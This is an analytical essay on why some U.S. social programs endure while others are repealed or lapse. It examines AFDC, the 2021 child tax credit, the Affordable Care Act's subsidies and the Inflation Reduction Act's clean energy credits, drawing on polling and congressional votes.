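AFDC, the cash benefit for poor families that Reagan had cut in 1981, lasted much longer. Congress created it in 1935, in the same law as Social Security, and abolished it in 1996. The replacement, Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, gave states fixed grants, required many recipients to work and generally limited federally funded aid to five years. Congress did not index the grants to inflation, so their real value began to fall through drift.

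The political scientist Joe Soss interviewed AFDC recipients in the 1990s and compared them with people who received Social Security disability benefits. AFDC recipients depended on caseworkers who repeatedly checked their circumstances and could cut off their aid. Many concluded that complaining was useless or risky and came to expect the same treatment from government in general. Disability recipients had fewer such encounters and more often believed that officials would listen. Galvin and Thurston cite Soss's work in *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool* as evidence that a program can disempower the people who use it. Finland's basic income, which came with few conditions, seems to have had the opposite effect.

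People who receive disability benefits have usually worked and paid payroll taxes for years, so some of them may have had more confidence in government before they applied. Soss's interviews can't fully separate any earlier confidence from the effect of the programs, but they offer a good explanation of why millions of welfare recipients put up so little organized resistance in 1996.

The reformers said AFDC encouraged long-term dependence. The 1996 law's stated purposes include ending needy parents' dependence on government benefits by promoting work and marriage, and reducing births outside marriage. Bill Clinton, who signed it, had promised in 1992 to "end welfare as we know it." Racial attitudes also mattered. The political scientist Martin Gilens found that white Americans' opposition to welfare was closely tied to a stereotype of Black people as lazy.

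AFDC fits two of Jacobs and Weaver's mechanisms. Politicians could win votes by describing recipients as undeserving, and Congress had already tried to fix the program with a 1988 law that expanded work and training programs for recipients. The number of families on AFDC still grew by about a third between 1989 and 1994, largely because of a recession and other changes outside the program. Meanwhile, most states had received federal permission to experiment with work rules or time limits, which gave reformers several alternatives.

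A thermostatic response may have contributed, because the program was reaching more families. But policy drift had been eroding the average benefit, so a public responding to generosity should have wanted the benefit raised. People who called for abolishing the program objected to what they believed it did to people, and the thermostat model does not cover such judgments.

Some Democrats hoped that once welfare required work, voters would support more spending on the poor. Galvin and Thurston report that Soss and Sanford Schram later found no significant shift of this kind in public opinion. The reform did weaken the program's few defenders. EconoFact's *Enacting Lasting Policies in an Era of Gridlock* (2021) explains that the reform reduced the number of recipients and moved many decisions to the states, so advocates had to organize in fifty states instead of in one place.

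### The child tax credit of 2021

In March 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress raised the federal child tax credit from $2,000 per child to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older children. It also extended the full amount to families who earned too little to owe income tax. From July, the government paid half the credit in monthly installments. A family with children aged four and eight typically received $550 a month. The payments went to the families of about 60 million children.

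The payments were regular, visible and nearly automatic. In April 2021, EconoFact called the law's main benefits popular and expected them to build support and be hard to cut. It noted that Congress had authorized many of them for only a year or two, and inferred that their advocates were counting on policy feedback to get them renewed. In November the House passed a bill that would have extended the larger credit for one year. Every Senate Republican opposed the bill, the Democratic senator Joe Manchin withheld the vote his party needed, and the monthly payments stopped in December.

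Jamila Michener, writing for the Roosevelt Institute, reports that journalists then asked why such a large benefit had failed to create its own constituency. She describes an apparent absence of short-term feedback but notes that researchers usually need to look back over a longer period. Families had received only six payments, while Social Security took fifteen years to become secure, so the apparent lack of feedback is weak evidence about what a permanent child benefit would have done. A poll showing general approval would not have settled the matter either, because it would not show how many parents would have changed their vote over the payments.

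The loss was also less obvious because most middle-income families still had the old $2,000 credit, and many received the second half of the larger credit as a tax refund in the spring of 2022, after the monthly payments had ended. The poorest families, who were the least organized, lost the most because the old credit gave them little or nothing. In 2025 Congress raised the ordinary credit to $2,200 without restoring the monthly payments or the full amount for the poorest families.

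Poland's child payments, by contrast, had no expiry date, so anyone who wanted to end them had to propose taking money from parents, which no party was willing to do by 2019. In the United States, opponents only had to block a new law, so the veto points that protect an established program worked against this one.

### Predicting which programs will last

Patashnik and Zelizer look for the reasons in a program's design and in what politicians do after enactment. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and abolished the board that had protected them from competition, which made the old arrangement hard to restore. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but left lobbyists and tax committees working under the same rules, and new loopholes soon appeared. Model Cities, an antipoverty program of the 1960s, began as a plan to concentrate money on about a dozen cities. To win votes, Congress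 made 227 districts eligible without adding funds, so no city received enough money to make the program worth defending.

Opponents can also organize after a law passes. Patashnik stresses in *Limiting Policy Backlash* that policies sometimes provoke a backlash. A program's supporters may relax once it is enacted, while the people who lose from it have a new reason to act.

Several features seem to separate the failed programs from the durable ones, though none does so reliably:

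| Program | When people paid and received | Standing of recipients | Legal duration | Organized defenders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security pensions, 1935 | Payroll tax three years before monthly benefits | Seen as having earned them | Permanent | Mainly its own officials at first | Survived |
| AFDC, 1935 | Benefits from general revenue | Stigmatized | Permanent | Few | Abolished after 61 years |
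| Medicare catastrophic coverage, 1988 | Premiums well ahead of most benefits | Respected | Permanent | AARP, without many of its members | Repealed in 17 months |
| Polish child payments, 2016 | Benefits from general revenue | Broadly respected | Permanent | The governing party, later every party | Survived |
| Larger US child tax credit, 2021 | Benefits from general revenue | Mixed | One year | Few | Lapsed |

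One objection to such lists is that scholars draw them up after they know what happened. Campbell has made this complaint about research on self-reinforcing feedback, which tends to study programs where feedback appeared, and it also applies to studies of failed programs. Almost any program has some weakness that would look fatal in hindsight. Social Security also collected taxes before it paid pensions, and AFDC survived for six decades despite its stigma. The 2001 income tax cuts had an expiry date, yet Congress made most of them permanent. Congress extended the extra health insurance subsidies it had created alongside the child credit once before they expired at the end of 2025.

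Counting every program, whether or not it survived, avoids part of this problem. Patashnik and Zelizer cite research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who found that a federal spending program has about a 1 percent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, so roughly nine in ten survive their first decade. The risk rises when the party balance in Congress differs from what it was when the program began. Other research links opposition at enactment to later amendments, but the 1988 law was repealed even though it had passed by huge margins.

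Forecasts are a harder test than explanations made after the outcome. EconoFact's prediction about the child benefits was reasonable but wrong, probably because EconoFact gave too much weight to how visible they were and too little to the need for a new law. In October 1988, a reader of Christensen and Kasten's paper could have seen that premiums would run far ahead of benefits and that retirees with good insurance would pay twice. But the paper also showed that 70 percent of enrollees would gain, so the reader might well have concluded that the law was safe from repeal.

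## The Affordable Care Act from enactment to the expiry of its enhanced subsidies

The Affordable Care Act (ACA), the health insurance law that President Obama signed in March 2010, looked much less secure than the Medicare expansion of 1988. No Republican voted for its final passage, and Republicans campaigned on repealing it in each of the next four national elections. In 2017 they controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress, but repeal failed in the Senate by one vote. But at the end of 2025, Congress let a temporary increase in the law's subsidies expire, even though about three-quarters of Americans wanted to keep it.

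### Medicaid, marketplaces and the mandate

The law offered Medicaid to nearly all adults with incomes up to 138 percent of the poverty level, with the federal government eventually paying 90 percent of the cost. In 2012 the Supreme Court let states decline this expansion. By the 2016 election 31 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it, and nine more states have done so since.

People without insurance from an employer or a public program can buy private plans on marketplaces, which are websites run by the federal government or a state. Tax credits lower the premiums for most buyers. Insurers may not refuse sick people or charge them more. These rules give healthy people a reason to wait until they fall ill to buy insurance, so the law also contained an individual mandate, a tax penalty for most people who went uninsured.

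Many of the law's benefits are hard to trace back to it. Marketplace customers buy their plans from private companies, and many states run Medicaid under a different name. In February 2024, only 39 percent of adults knew that the law stops insurers from refusing people because of their medical history, according to KFF's *5 Charts About Public Opinion on the Affordable Care Act* (2024). About 70 percent knew this in June 2010. Most people want to keep this protection, but many no longer connect it with the law.

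### Sixteen years of polling

KFF, a nonprofit organization for health policy research and polling, has asked Americans for their opinion of the law since its first month. These readings come from KFF's *Kaiser Health Tracking Poll* (2017):

| Date | Favorable | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|
| April 2010, just after enactment | 46% | 40% |
| November 2013, after the marketplaces' failed launch | 33% | 49% |
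| October 2016, before the election | 45% | 45% |
| November 2016, after the election | 43% | 45% |
| February 2017 | 48% | 42% |
| July 2017, during the repeal attempt | 50% | 44% |
| August 2017, after the Senate vote | 52% | 39% |

In the latest poll, from March 2026, 61 percent of the public viewed the Affordable Care Act favorably. KFF's *After 16 Years, Partisans Still View the Affordable Care Act Very Differently* (2026) reports favorable views among 90 percent of Democrats, 64 percent of independents and 32 percent of Republicans.

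KFF changed the wording of its question during 2017, which could account for a point or two of that year's rise in favorable opinion. But favorable opinion had already climbed five points by February under the old wording. A review of 102 polls from 2010 to 2019, which KFF summarizes in *The Past, Present, And Possible Future Of Public Opinion* (2020), found only two lasting shifts. Opinion worsened after the technical failures of the first enrollment period and improved after Donald Trump's election and the Republican attempts at repeal.

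The law's problems in autumn 2013 fit the account of self-undermining feedback that Oberlander and Weaver wrote with it in mind. Insurers canceled millions of old policies that did not meet the new rules, although Obama had promised that people could keep plans they liked, and the website meant to sell the replacements didn't work. The losses came before most of the benefits, as they had in 1989. This time the president could veto a repeal, and when he left office people had been receiving the benefits for three years.

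### The repeal attempt of 2017

Republicans had serious complaints about the law. Average premiums for people who bought their own insurance had roughly doubled since 2013 in the states that used the federal marketplace, and buyers who earned too much for a tax credit paid the whole increase. Several insurers had left the marketplaces. Many Republicans also objected in principle to a penalty for not buying a private product, and to the cost of covering adults through Medicaid.

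Senate Democrats had enough votes for a filibuster, so Republicans used reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. They held 52 seats and could afford to lose two. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, forecast large coverage losses from every version:

| Bill | Main provisions | Additional uninsured people in 2026 | Outcome |
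|---|---|---|---|
| American Health Care Act | Phased out extra federal money for the Medicaid expansion, limited federal Medicaid spending per person, based credits mainly on age | 23 million | Passed the House 217–213 in May |
| Better Care Reconciliation Act | Similar Medicaid cuts, smaller income-based credits | 22 million (first version) | Failed in the Senate 43–57 |
| Obamacare Repeal Reconciliation Act | Ended the Medicaid expansion and the credits after two years, with no replacement | 32 million | Failed in the Senate 45–55 |
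| Health Care Freedom Act, or "skinny repeal" | Ended the mandate penalty and suspended a similar one for employers | 16 million | Failed in the Senate 49–51 on July 28 |

The House passed its bill before the CBO had finished estimating the effects of the final version. The Senate bills had no public hearings.

Governors were among the most effective opponents of the bills, because a state that lost the expansion money would have to replace it or take insurance away from its residents. Brian Sandoval of Nevada and John Kasich of Ohio, both Republicans, had expanded Medicaid and publicly opposed the cuts. The main associations of hospitals and doctors also opposed the bills. Hospitals in expansion states had been treating fewer patients who could not pay. People with chronic illnesses spoke at lawmakers' public meetings all spring, and in June the police removed disabled protesters from outside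 the office of the Senate majority leader, Mitch McConnell.

Three Republicans joined all 48 members of the Democratic caucus to defeat the last bill. Susan Collins of Maine and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska had also voted against opening the debate. John McCain of Arizona had voted to open it and had supported the Better Care bill, but he objected to writing such a law in secret and without the other party.

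A state's stake in the expansion does not explain all of these votes. Maine had not expanded Medicaid, while Dean Heller of Nevada, Rob Portman of Ohio and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, all Republicans from states that had, voted for the skinny repeal. But that bill left the expansion in place, and two days earlier all three had voted against the bill that would have ended it. The expansion therefore seems to have had Republican defenders that the rest of the law lacked.

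In a KFF poll the week after the vote, 60 percent of the public said the bill's failure was a good thing, but not all of them wanted to keep the law (Kirzinger, DiJulio and colleagues 2017, *Kaiser Health Tracking Poll*). That total includes the 34 percent of the public who opposed repeal and the 23 percent who supported repeal efforts but disliked this bill. Among those who welcomed the result, 40 percent gave most of the credit to the general public and 35 percent to Republicans who voted no.

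Congress still removed one part of the law in December 2017, when it passed a tax bill that reduced the mandate penalty to zero from 2019. The penalty was the part of the law that people could most easily feel as a loss, and it had no recipients to defend it. It helped lower premiums by bringing healthier customers into the market, but that benefit reached people only indirectly. The marketplaces survived without the penalty, partly because the credits still protected most buyers from premium increases. The number of uninsured people rose far less than the CBO had first forecast.

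### Benefits, threats and the thermostat

One explanation for the law's growing popularity is that people came to like what it gave them. The political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Suzanne Mettler interviewed the same people every two years from 2010 onward. Those who came to believe that the law had improved access to insurance and care also became more supportive of it, while party loyalty and distrust of government held down support among others. Following the same people gives much better evidence than comparing different samples, but it doesn't settle whether the belief or the support came first, because someone who warms to the law for another reason may then start to notice its benefits.

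Daniel Hopkins and Kalind Parish used KFF's polls to compare opinion in states that accepted the expansion with opinion in states that refused it, a method that depends less on what people perceive. They found that expansion made people with low incomes somewhat more favorable to the law. Such an effect can't change the national figures much. If expansion raised support by 5 points among the poorest fifth of adults, it would add only 1 point to the total. In *Stable Condition* (2023), Hopkins argues that attitudes toward the law were remarkably stable and that neither personal experience nor politicians' messages changed them much.

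Benefits alone also do not explain when opinion improved. Coverage grew most in 2014 and 2015, when opinion hardly improved. Favorable opinion rose from 43 to 48 percent between November 2016 and February 2017, although the benefits did not change.

The prospect of losing those benefits did change. The share with a "very favorable" view of the law rose from 19 percent in October 2016 to 30 percent in August 2017, while the share with a "very unfavorable" view fell from 32 to 29 percent. For years the law's opponents had felt more strongly about it than its supporters, and KFF dates the end of this gap to the spring of 2017, when Congress was debating repeal. A threat to a small program can also frighten many people who do not use it, because they overestimate what they have at stake. Only 8 percent of adults had bought their own plan, yet 60 percent told Kirzinger and colleagues that higher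 marketplace premiums would hurt their families.

Republican opinion had begun to soften even earlier. The Washington Post's *Obamacare starts looking better after election, poll finds* reports that 69 percent of Republicans supported repeal in October 2016 and only about half supported full repeal a month later. KFF's president, Drew Altman, warned against drawing strong conclusions from one poll. But it makes sense that some voters who had demanded repeal became cautious once it could happen.

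The increase was broad enough to suggest a thermostatic response as well. Favorable opinion rose by 7 points among Democrats, 11 among independents and 9 among Republicans between November 2016 and August 2017, while support for other public spending also grew. But policy had barely changed by February, so people would have had to react to expected cuts rather than actual ones.

The thermostatic model fits the next few years less well. Democrats regained power in 2021 and made the subsidies larger, and marketplace enrollment roughly doubled within four years. Under the model, support for the law should have fallen, but favorable opinion stayed ahead of unfavorable opinion and stood at 64 percent in late 2025. A favorability question does not measure whether people want more or less of a policy, so the polls may have missed some shift toward wanting less. Still, a reaction against the first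 Trump administration cannot by itself explain support that continued after that administration ended.

The threat of repeal, along with a smaller thermostatic response, best explains when opinion changed. The threat probably raised support because people now had benefits to lose, whereas in 2010 nobody yet had coverage under the law. But the rise in support may have done little to prevent repeal. Jacob Hacker and Pierson argue that organized interests, especially hospitals and state governments with money at stake, mattered more than the change in public opinion. The votes fit their view fairly well. The House passed a bill that most of the public disliked, while the Senate bills that cut Medicaid lost the votes of Republicans whose governors had expanded it. But hospitals had nearly as much reason to oppose the skinny repeal, and it came within one vote of passing.

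### Medicaid in the 2025 budget law

After Republicans regained control of the presidency and Congress in 2025, they passed a budget law that kept the Medicaid expansion but made coverage harder to get and keep. Trump signed it on July 4. Many adults covered by the expansion must show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering, starting no later than January 2027, and states must check their eligibility every six months rather than once a year. The law also limits states' use of taxes on hospitals and other providers to fund their share of Medicaid's cost. The CBO expected the law to reduce federal Medicaid spending by about $900 billion over ten years. It forecast that the law as a whole would leave 10 million more people uninsured by 2034, about half of them because of the work requirement.

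Republicans argued that adults who can work should do so in return for coverage, and that stricter checks would preserve Medicaid for children, disabled people and the elderly. Democrats answered that most recipients already work or have a good reason not to, and that the rules would remove people who failed to file the right forms. The best evidence comes from Arkansas, which tried a work requirement in 2018. More than 18,000 people lost coverage within months, and researchers found no increase in employment.

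In June 2025, 64 percent of adults had an unfavorable view of the bill, as did two-thirds of Republicans outside Trump's MAGA movement, according to SSRS's *KFF Health Tracking Poll* (2025). Hospitals opposed the Medicaid cuts, as they had in 2017. The Senate still passed the bill 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

Republicans may have learned to make their cuts less traceable, and their bill did make them less traceable. They combined the cuts with a reduction in clean energy tax credits and an extension of the 2017 tax cuts, which were about to expire, so a senator who voted no would also have been voting for a tax increase. They dropped a proposal to reduce the 90 percent federal share, which would have prompted some states to end the expansion at once. People will start losing coverage under the work requirement only after the 2026 midterm elections, unless their state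 chooses to begin sooner. Reagan had also combined his first cuts in one bill, and Pierson describes this kind of delay in his account of obfuscation.

### The enhanced credits and the shutdown

The temporary subsidies began in March 2021, in the same pandemic law that enlarged the child tax credit. Congress increased the marketplace credits and offered them for the first time to people earning more than four times the poverty level. In 2022 Democrats extended them through 2025. The table compares the two sets of rules for a single 60-year-old who buys a standard plan costing $14,000 in 2026:

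| Yearly income | Yearly premium with the enhanced credits | Yearly premium without them |
|---|---|---|
| $28,000 | about $320 | about $1,560 |
| $45,000 | about $2,480 | about $4,310 |
| $65,000 | about $5,530 | $14,000 |

The person earning $65,000 loses the entire credit, because the original law cuts it off at $62,600 for someone living alone.

In the fall of 2025 Senate Democrats refused to pass a temporary spending bill unless it extended the enhanced credits. The government shut down on October 1 and stayed closed for a record 43 days. Democrats argued that millions of people would drop their insurance if the credits expired, and that the healthiest would leave first, raising premiums for everyone else.

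Republicans replied that Congress had created the larger credits for a pandemic that was over. The CBO estimated that making them permanent would cost about $350 billion over ten years, and the money went to insurance companies and in some cases to households with high incomes. Republicans also said that plans with no premium invited fraud, because a broker could enroll people without their knowledge. They had some evidence for this, since Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, obtained subsidized coverage for most of the applicants it invented.

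The extension was more popular than the law itself. In one poll, 78 percent of adults wanted it, including 59 percent of Republicans. In a later poll, taken in the sixth week of the shutdown, about three-quarters of adults still did, but Republican support had fallen to half (SSRS, *KFF Health Tracking Poll*, 2025). Republican voters appear to have moved toward their leaders' position as the argument went on.

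Eight members of the Democratic caucus ended the shutdown in November by voting to reopen the government in return for a promised vote on the credits. In December a three-year extension received 51 votes in the Senate, including four from Republicans, but needed 60. A Republican plan to put money into health savings accounts instead of extending the credits also fell short. The credits expired on December 31. In January the House passed the three-year extension by 230 votes to 196, with 17 Republicans in favor, but the Senate did not pass it.

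### Enrollment after the credits expired

About 23.1 million people signed up for 2026 coverage, over a million fewer than the year before, according to The Fiscal Times' *Obamacare Enrollment Could Fall by About 5 Million This Year* (2026). KFF (2026) projected that enrollment, which requires paying premiums as well as signing up, would fall from 22.3 million in 2025 to about 17.5 million, a decline of 21.5 percent.

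Premium payments rose by 58 percent on average. Newsday puts the increase at $65 a month, which implies a rise from roughly $112 to $177. That average understates the loss, because many people avoided a larger increase by choosing a worse plan. The average deductible, the amount a patient pays before insurance covers most care, grew by more than $1,000.

Enrollment fell in every state except New Mexico. KFF's *Affordable Care Act* notes that New Mexico was the only state to replace the lost federal money in full. Others, including California, Colorado and Maryland, replaced part of it. KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026) found that enrollment fell 6 percent in states that run their own enrollment systems and 15 percent in the federal marketplace. These February counts probably still included some returning customers who had stopped paying, since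 people with credits have a three-month grace period. That would explain part of the difference between these declines and the 21.5 percent decline forecast for the year.

New Mexico's result is good evidence that the expiry caused most of the decline. The gap between state and federal marketplaces is harder to interpret because the federal marketplace serves most of the states that refused the Medicaid expansion, where many poor adults had been getting free marketplace plans. Officials had also found most of the suspicious enrollments in the federal marketplace. In September 2026 Vice President Vance announced plans to cancel the coverage of nearly 760,000 people, citing fraud (PBS News, *Health care costs a major concern for voters ahead of midterms*, 2026).

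Leaving the marketplace did not always mean losing insurance. KFF's *Cost Concerns and Coverage Changes* (2026) followed up with 1,117 adults who had marketplace plans in 2025 and found that 69 percent had enrolled again, 22 percent had other coverage and 9 percent were uninsured. Some of this movement happens every year as people change jobs or turn 65. Half of those who stayed said their costs were "a lot higher."

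Among these enrollees, 78 percent thought Congress had been wrong to let the credits expire, including 58 percent of Republicans. Yet among those registered to vote, only 27 percent of Republicans expected health costs to have a major effect on whether they voted, compared with 67 percent of Democrats. There were over 20 million beneficiaries, but they were divided by party, and the Republicans among them were mostly unwilling to act on the loss.

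Favorable opinion of the law fell from 64 to 58 percent by January 2026, just after benefits had been cut. Neither the thermostat nor the threat of loss would predict this decline. *A Focus on Affordability*, from Pennsylvania's hospital association (HAP), attributes it mainly to Republicans, whose favorable share dropped from 36 percent in September to 22 percent. Republican leaders had spent the winter blaming the law for high premiums. By March the Republican figure had recovered to 32 percent, so the drop was probably temporary.

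### Health costs in the 2026 midterms

In a statement that KFF published in January, Altman argued that Republicans had won the legislative fight over the expiry but had also made health costs a bigger concern for voters, which Democrats could exploit. Democrats' lead on the issue later widened, with voters trusting them over Republicans on health costs by 37 to 26 percent in April and by 42 to 22 percent in September, according to KFF's *Cost of Health Care and Gas Top Voters' Midterm Concerns*.

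Democratic candidates blamed Republicans for ending the credits, while many Republicans blamed the law and called it unaffordable. Republicans also campaigned on fraud. KFF's *Costs Are the Top Health Care Issue for Voters in the Midterms* (2026) found that fraud was the health issue that most concerned Republican voters. In the same survey, 70 percent of adults thought there was at least some fraud in the marketplaces, but 90 percent thought the same of the federal tax system. For Medicaid, 72 percent said access for eligible people was more important than preventing fraud.

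KFF's *Midterm Voters Give Democrats a Big Advantage to Handle Health Care* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 19-point advantage on handling health care in surveys of people who voted in November. Six in ten voters were "very concerned" about health costs. In the main battleground states, about two-thirds of these very concerned voters chose the Democratic Senate candidate and about three in ten chose the Republican, according to KFF's *New Midterm Polling Analyses Capture the Role of Health Costs and Abortion* (2026). In 2024, Trump led 54 to 44 percent among the voters most worried about health costs.

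This reversal suggests that the expiry hurt Republicans, but worried voters may punish whichever party is in power, which in 2024 was the Democrats. Health costs were also rising for people with insurance from an employer, whom the credits did not affect. Altman argues in KFF's *Health in the 2026 Midterms Roundup* (2026) that health costs mattered as one part of the cost of living, not as a separate issue. The enrollees who lost money were too few to account for most of the change.

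The public seemed to want more from government after the cuts. About six in ten midterm voters favored a larger federal role in health care. In October, 66 percent of the public supported a national health plan, or "Medicare-for-All," the highest share since KFF began asking about it under that name in 2016. This looks like a thermostatic response, but the support was not firm. It dropped to 35 percent when interviewers mentioned higher taxes and to 24 percent when they mentioned possible treatment delays.

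### Repeal and renewal

The enhanced credits had roughly 20 million recipients, about as many as the Medicaid expansion, and more public support than the law as a whole, so neither the number of recipients nor popularity can explain why the credits ended while the rest of the law survived. The credits, like the larger child tax credit, had an expiry date, so their supporters needed 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and Trump's signature to keep them. In 2017, by contrast, the law's opponents had to pass a bill to repeal it.

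If Congress had made the credits permanent in 2022, Republicans would have needed 50 senators and the vice president to repeal them through reconciliation. A repeal would probably have failed, because 51 senators voted for the extension in December 2025. Some of those votes may have been easy to cast because the extension was certain to fall short of the 60 it needed, but the comparison suggests that the expiry date mattered more than anything the recipients did. Democrats had chosen that date partly to limit the recorded cost of their bill, and counted on later lawmakers not to raise premiums for so many people.

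The law's original parts also had different defenders. A governor who loses Medicaid money faces a state budget shortfall, while the marketplace credits go from the Treasury to insurers and mostly bypass the states. Insurers lobbied for an extension of the enhanced credits, but they could raise their premiums or leave the marketplaces. KFF reports that marketplace premiums for 2027 are up by 13 percent on average and that more insurers are leaving than entering.

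Age alone does not protect even the older parts of the law. McCain's vote prevented a repeal in 2017, and the law was hardly entrenched if its survival depended on one senator. The Medicaid changes of 2025 could take effect only if both chambers voted for them, and both did. If the work requirement removes as many people as the CBO expects, the expansion will remain in force in forty states but cover millions fewer people. The requirement will also be hard to repeal, because a repeal would face the same veto points that stopped the extension of the credits.

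## The clean energy credits of the Inflation Reduction Act

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 allows a prospective test of policy feedback because many of its supporters predicted what would protect it. Democrats passed the law without any Republican votes. It created or modified 21 clean energy tax provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) Wage and Apprenticeship Requirements* (2025). Supporters expected companies to use the credits to build factories and power plants in Republican districts, whose representatives would then refuse to end the credits. In July 2025, a Republican Congress ended or shortened most of them.

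### The bet on Republican districts

The law mostly paid companies. A developer that spent $100 million on a solar farm could take $30 million off its taxes, or $40 million in some areas that depended on fossil fuels. Manufacturers received a credit for each battery or solar part they made in the United States. Households could get up to $7,500 for a new electric car and 30 percent of the cost of rooftop solar panels.

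CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate* calls the theory behind this design "winning coalitions," in which businesses and workers who gain from a policy press their legislators to keep it. Bharat Ramamurti, who helped run President Biden's industrial policy, said officials had tried to create the largest possible constituency by steering investment to Republican areas, as Olorunnipa reports in *Biden's climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it*. By CSIS's figures, Republican districts stood to receive 85 percent of the investment and 68 percent of the jobs. Biden predicted in December 2024 that undoing the investments would be "politically costly and economically unsound."

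*Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy* (Mihan and Fankhauser, January 2025) listed 32 House Republicans who might oppose repeal, at a time when a handful of defections could defeat a bill. Fourteen of them had signed a letter in August 2024 asking the Speaker to keep the credits. Mihan and Fankhauser chose the other 18 by scoring members on the clean energy investment announced in their districts, how competitive those districts were, and their environmental voting records. They expected Congress to end some credits, probably including those for electric cars, but to find it difficult to repeal much of the law. They also warned that party leaders might persuade even the letter's signers to vote for repeal.

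Their data already gave one reason to doubt the theory. Of the 25 House Republicans whose districts had attracted the most investment, only two had signed the letter. Nearly all the others held safe seats, where a Republican has more to fear from a primary challenger than from a Democrat.

### How the objectors voted

In March 2025, 21 House Republicans (2025) wrote to the chairman of the House tax-writing committee that companies had planned around the law's ten-year timelines and that early repeal would raise electricity bills. Siegel and Bikales (2025) reported in *More Republicans sign on to protect IRA credits* that the signers warned they might oppose the party's budget bill. But one signer, Buddy Carter of Georgia, said within days that the credits were "not a red line" for him, Brugger (2025) reported in *Green credits not a hill to die on for supportive Republicans*.

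By May the group had shrunk to 14 and was asking for less. Rep. Jen Kiggans' *Kiggans and Colleagues Issue Joint Statement on Clean Energy Tax Credit Reform* (2025) accepts a phase-out of the credits. It asks for more time to replace foreign suppliers, deadlines based on the start of construction rather than the start of operation, and a continued right to sell the credits to other companies.

The House passed its bill that month by 215 votes to 214, so one member switching from yes to no would have defeated it. Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA* reports that 13 of the 14 voted yes and that the other, Andrew Garbarino of New York, missed the vote but had meant to support the bill.

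The final version passed the House on July 3 by 218 votes to 214. Only two Republicans, Thomas Massie and Brian Fitzpatrick, voted no, according to Axios' *House passes Trump's "big, beautiful bill" after stamping out GOP rebellion* (2025). All 21 signers of the March letter voted yes. Mihan and Fankhauser had put Fitzpatrick on their list because of his environmental record and competitive seat, but had counted no clean energy investment in his district. The other 31 people on the list voted for the bill.

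However, the forecast was about a full repeal, and Congress passed only a partial one. The Senate dropped a proposed tax on wind and solar projects after several moderate senators objected. It also let wind and solar developers keep their credits if they started construction within a year, which was part of what the 14 House members had asked for. Local interests seem to have influenced the bill's terms, even though they didn't change anyone's final vote in the House.

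### Which credits survived

The table combines dates and ten-year estimates from Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation made the estimates.

| Credit | Main recipients | What the 2025 law did | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Households and businesses | Ended in September 2025 | Saves $190 billion |
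| Home solar, heat pumps and insulation | Homeowners | Ended in December 2025 | Saves $99 billion |
| Wind and solar power | Developers and investors | Requires construction to start by July 4, 2026, or operation by the end of 2027 | Saves about $191 billion, including smaller changes to other power projects |
| New nuclear, geothermal and battery storage | Developers and utilities | Kept, with a phaseout from 2034 | Included above |
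| Factory-made parts and critical minerals | Manufacturers and mining companies | Mostly kept, but ends for wind parts after 2027 | Saves $15 billion |
| Existing nuclear plants | Utilities | Kept | Almost none |
| Carbon capture | Oil and industrial companies | Increased for use in oil production | Costs $14 billion |
| Biofuels | Fuel producers and, indirectly, farmers | Extended by two years, with looser standards | Costs $26 billion |

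Households lost their credits faster than most companies did, which counts against the view that the law failed because it paid businesses instead of people. But a one-time credit gives households little reason to organize, unlike a pension, whose recipients would notice a missing check within a month. Someone who has already bought an electric car keeps the money, and someone who might buy one in 2028 may not know that a credit ever existed.

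The companies that kept their credits were often in industries with long-standing Republican support, such as oil, nuclear power and corn ethanol. *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (Balkir, 2026) traces the investment credit to 1978 and the production credit, which wind farms mainly use, to 1992, so the age of the credits does not explain why Congress treated wind and solar worse. The partisan origin of the 2022 law doesn't explain it either, since the same law created the credit for existing nuclear plants. Partisan origin may explain why other programs survived, however. Nordhaus, in *After the Green Vortex*, notes that the infrastructure and semiconductor laws of 2021 and 2022, which some Republicans had voted for, remained largely intact.

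The manufacturing credit offers the best support for the original theory. Of the 20 districts expected to receive the most investment from it, 17 had Republican representatives. All 17 voted for the bill, but it kept most of the credit. Republicans had another reason to keep the credit, because they wanted American factories to compete with China's. The surviving credit is also worth less than it appears, because a battery maker receives it only for batteries it sells, and Congress had just ended the subsidy for the cars that use them.

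### Notice without credit

One explanation for the weak defense is that few voters connected the projects with the law. *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* (Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley 2026) surveyed 5,026 adults in 2024 and measured how far each lived from new projects. Compared with others in the same state, and after adjusting for local economic conditions, people living closest to a new factory or a planned wind or solar farm were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to say they had noticed a project nearby. They were no more likely to hold Biden responsible for clean energy investment, and the study rules out an effect larger than about 7 points.

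Nationally, 41 percent held Biden responsible, 8 points fewer than held their governor responsible. The survey asked about investment "in your state," which may have favored governors. But Gazmararian and colleagues also collected public statements about 327 manufacturing projects and found that governors spoke about them more often than the White House did. Republican governors commented on 59 percent of the projects in their states and never credited Biden. Companies most often thanked governors and local officials. The researchers suspect that the White House held back partly because attaching Biden's name to a project could turn Republicans against it. If so, the White House had to choose between building a grateful constituency and making the program less partisan. Its caution did little good in Congress, where Republicans knew the law was Biden's.

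Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd interviewed people near two Ford battery plants for the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up*. Local leaders in Michigan and Kentucky welcomed the jobs but thought state money had secured the plants. They expected the projects to continue without federal credits. Union leaders in the building trades did connect the plants to federal policy, but one had trouble persuading his members that the Trump administration would take the benefits away.

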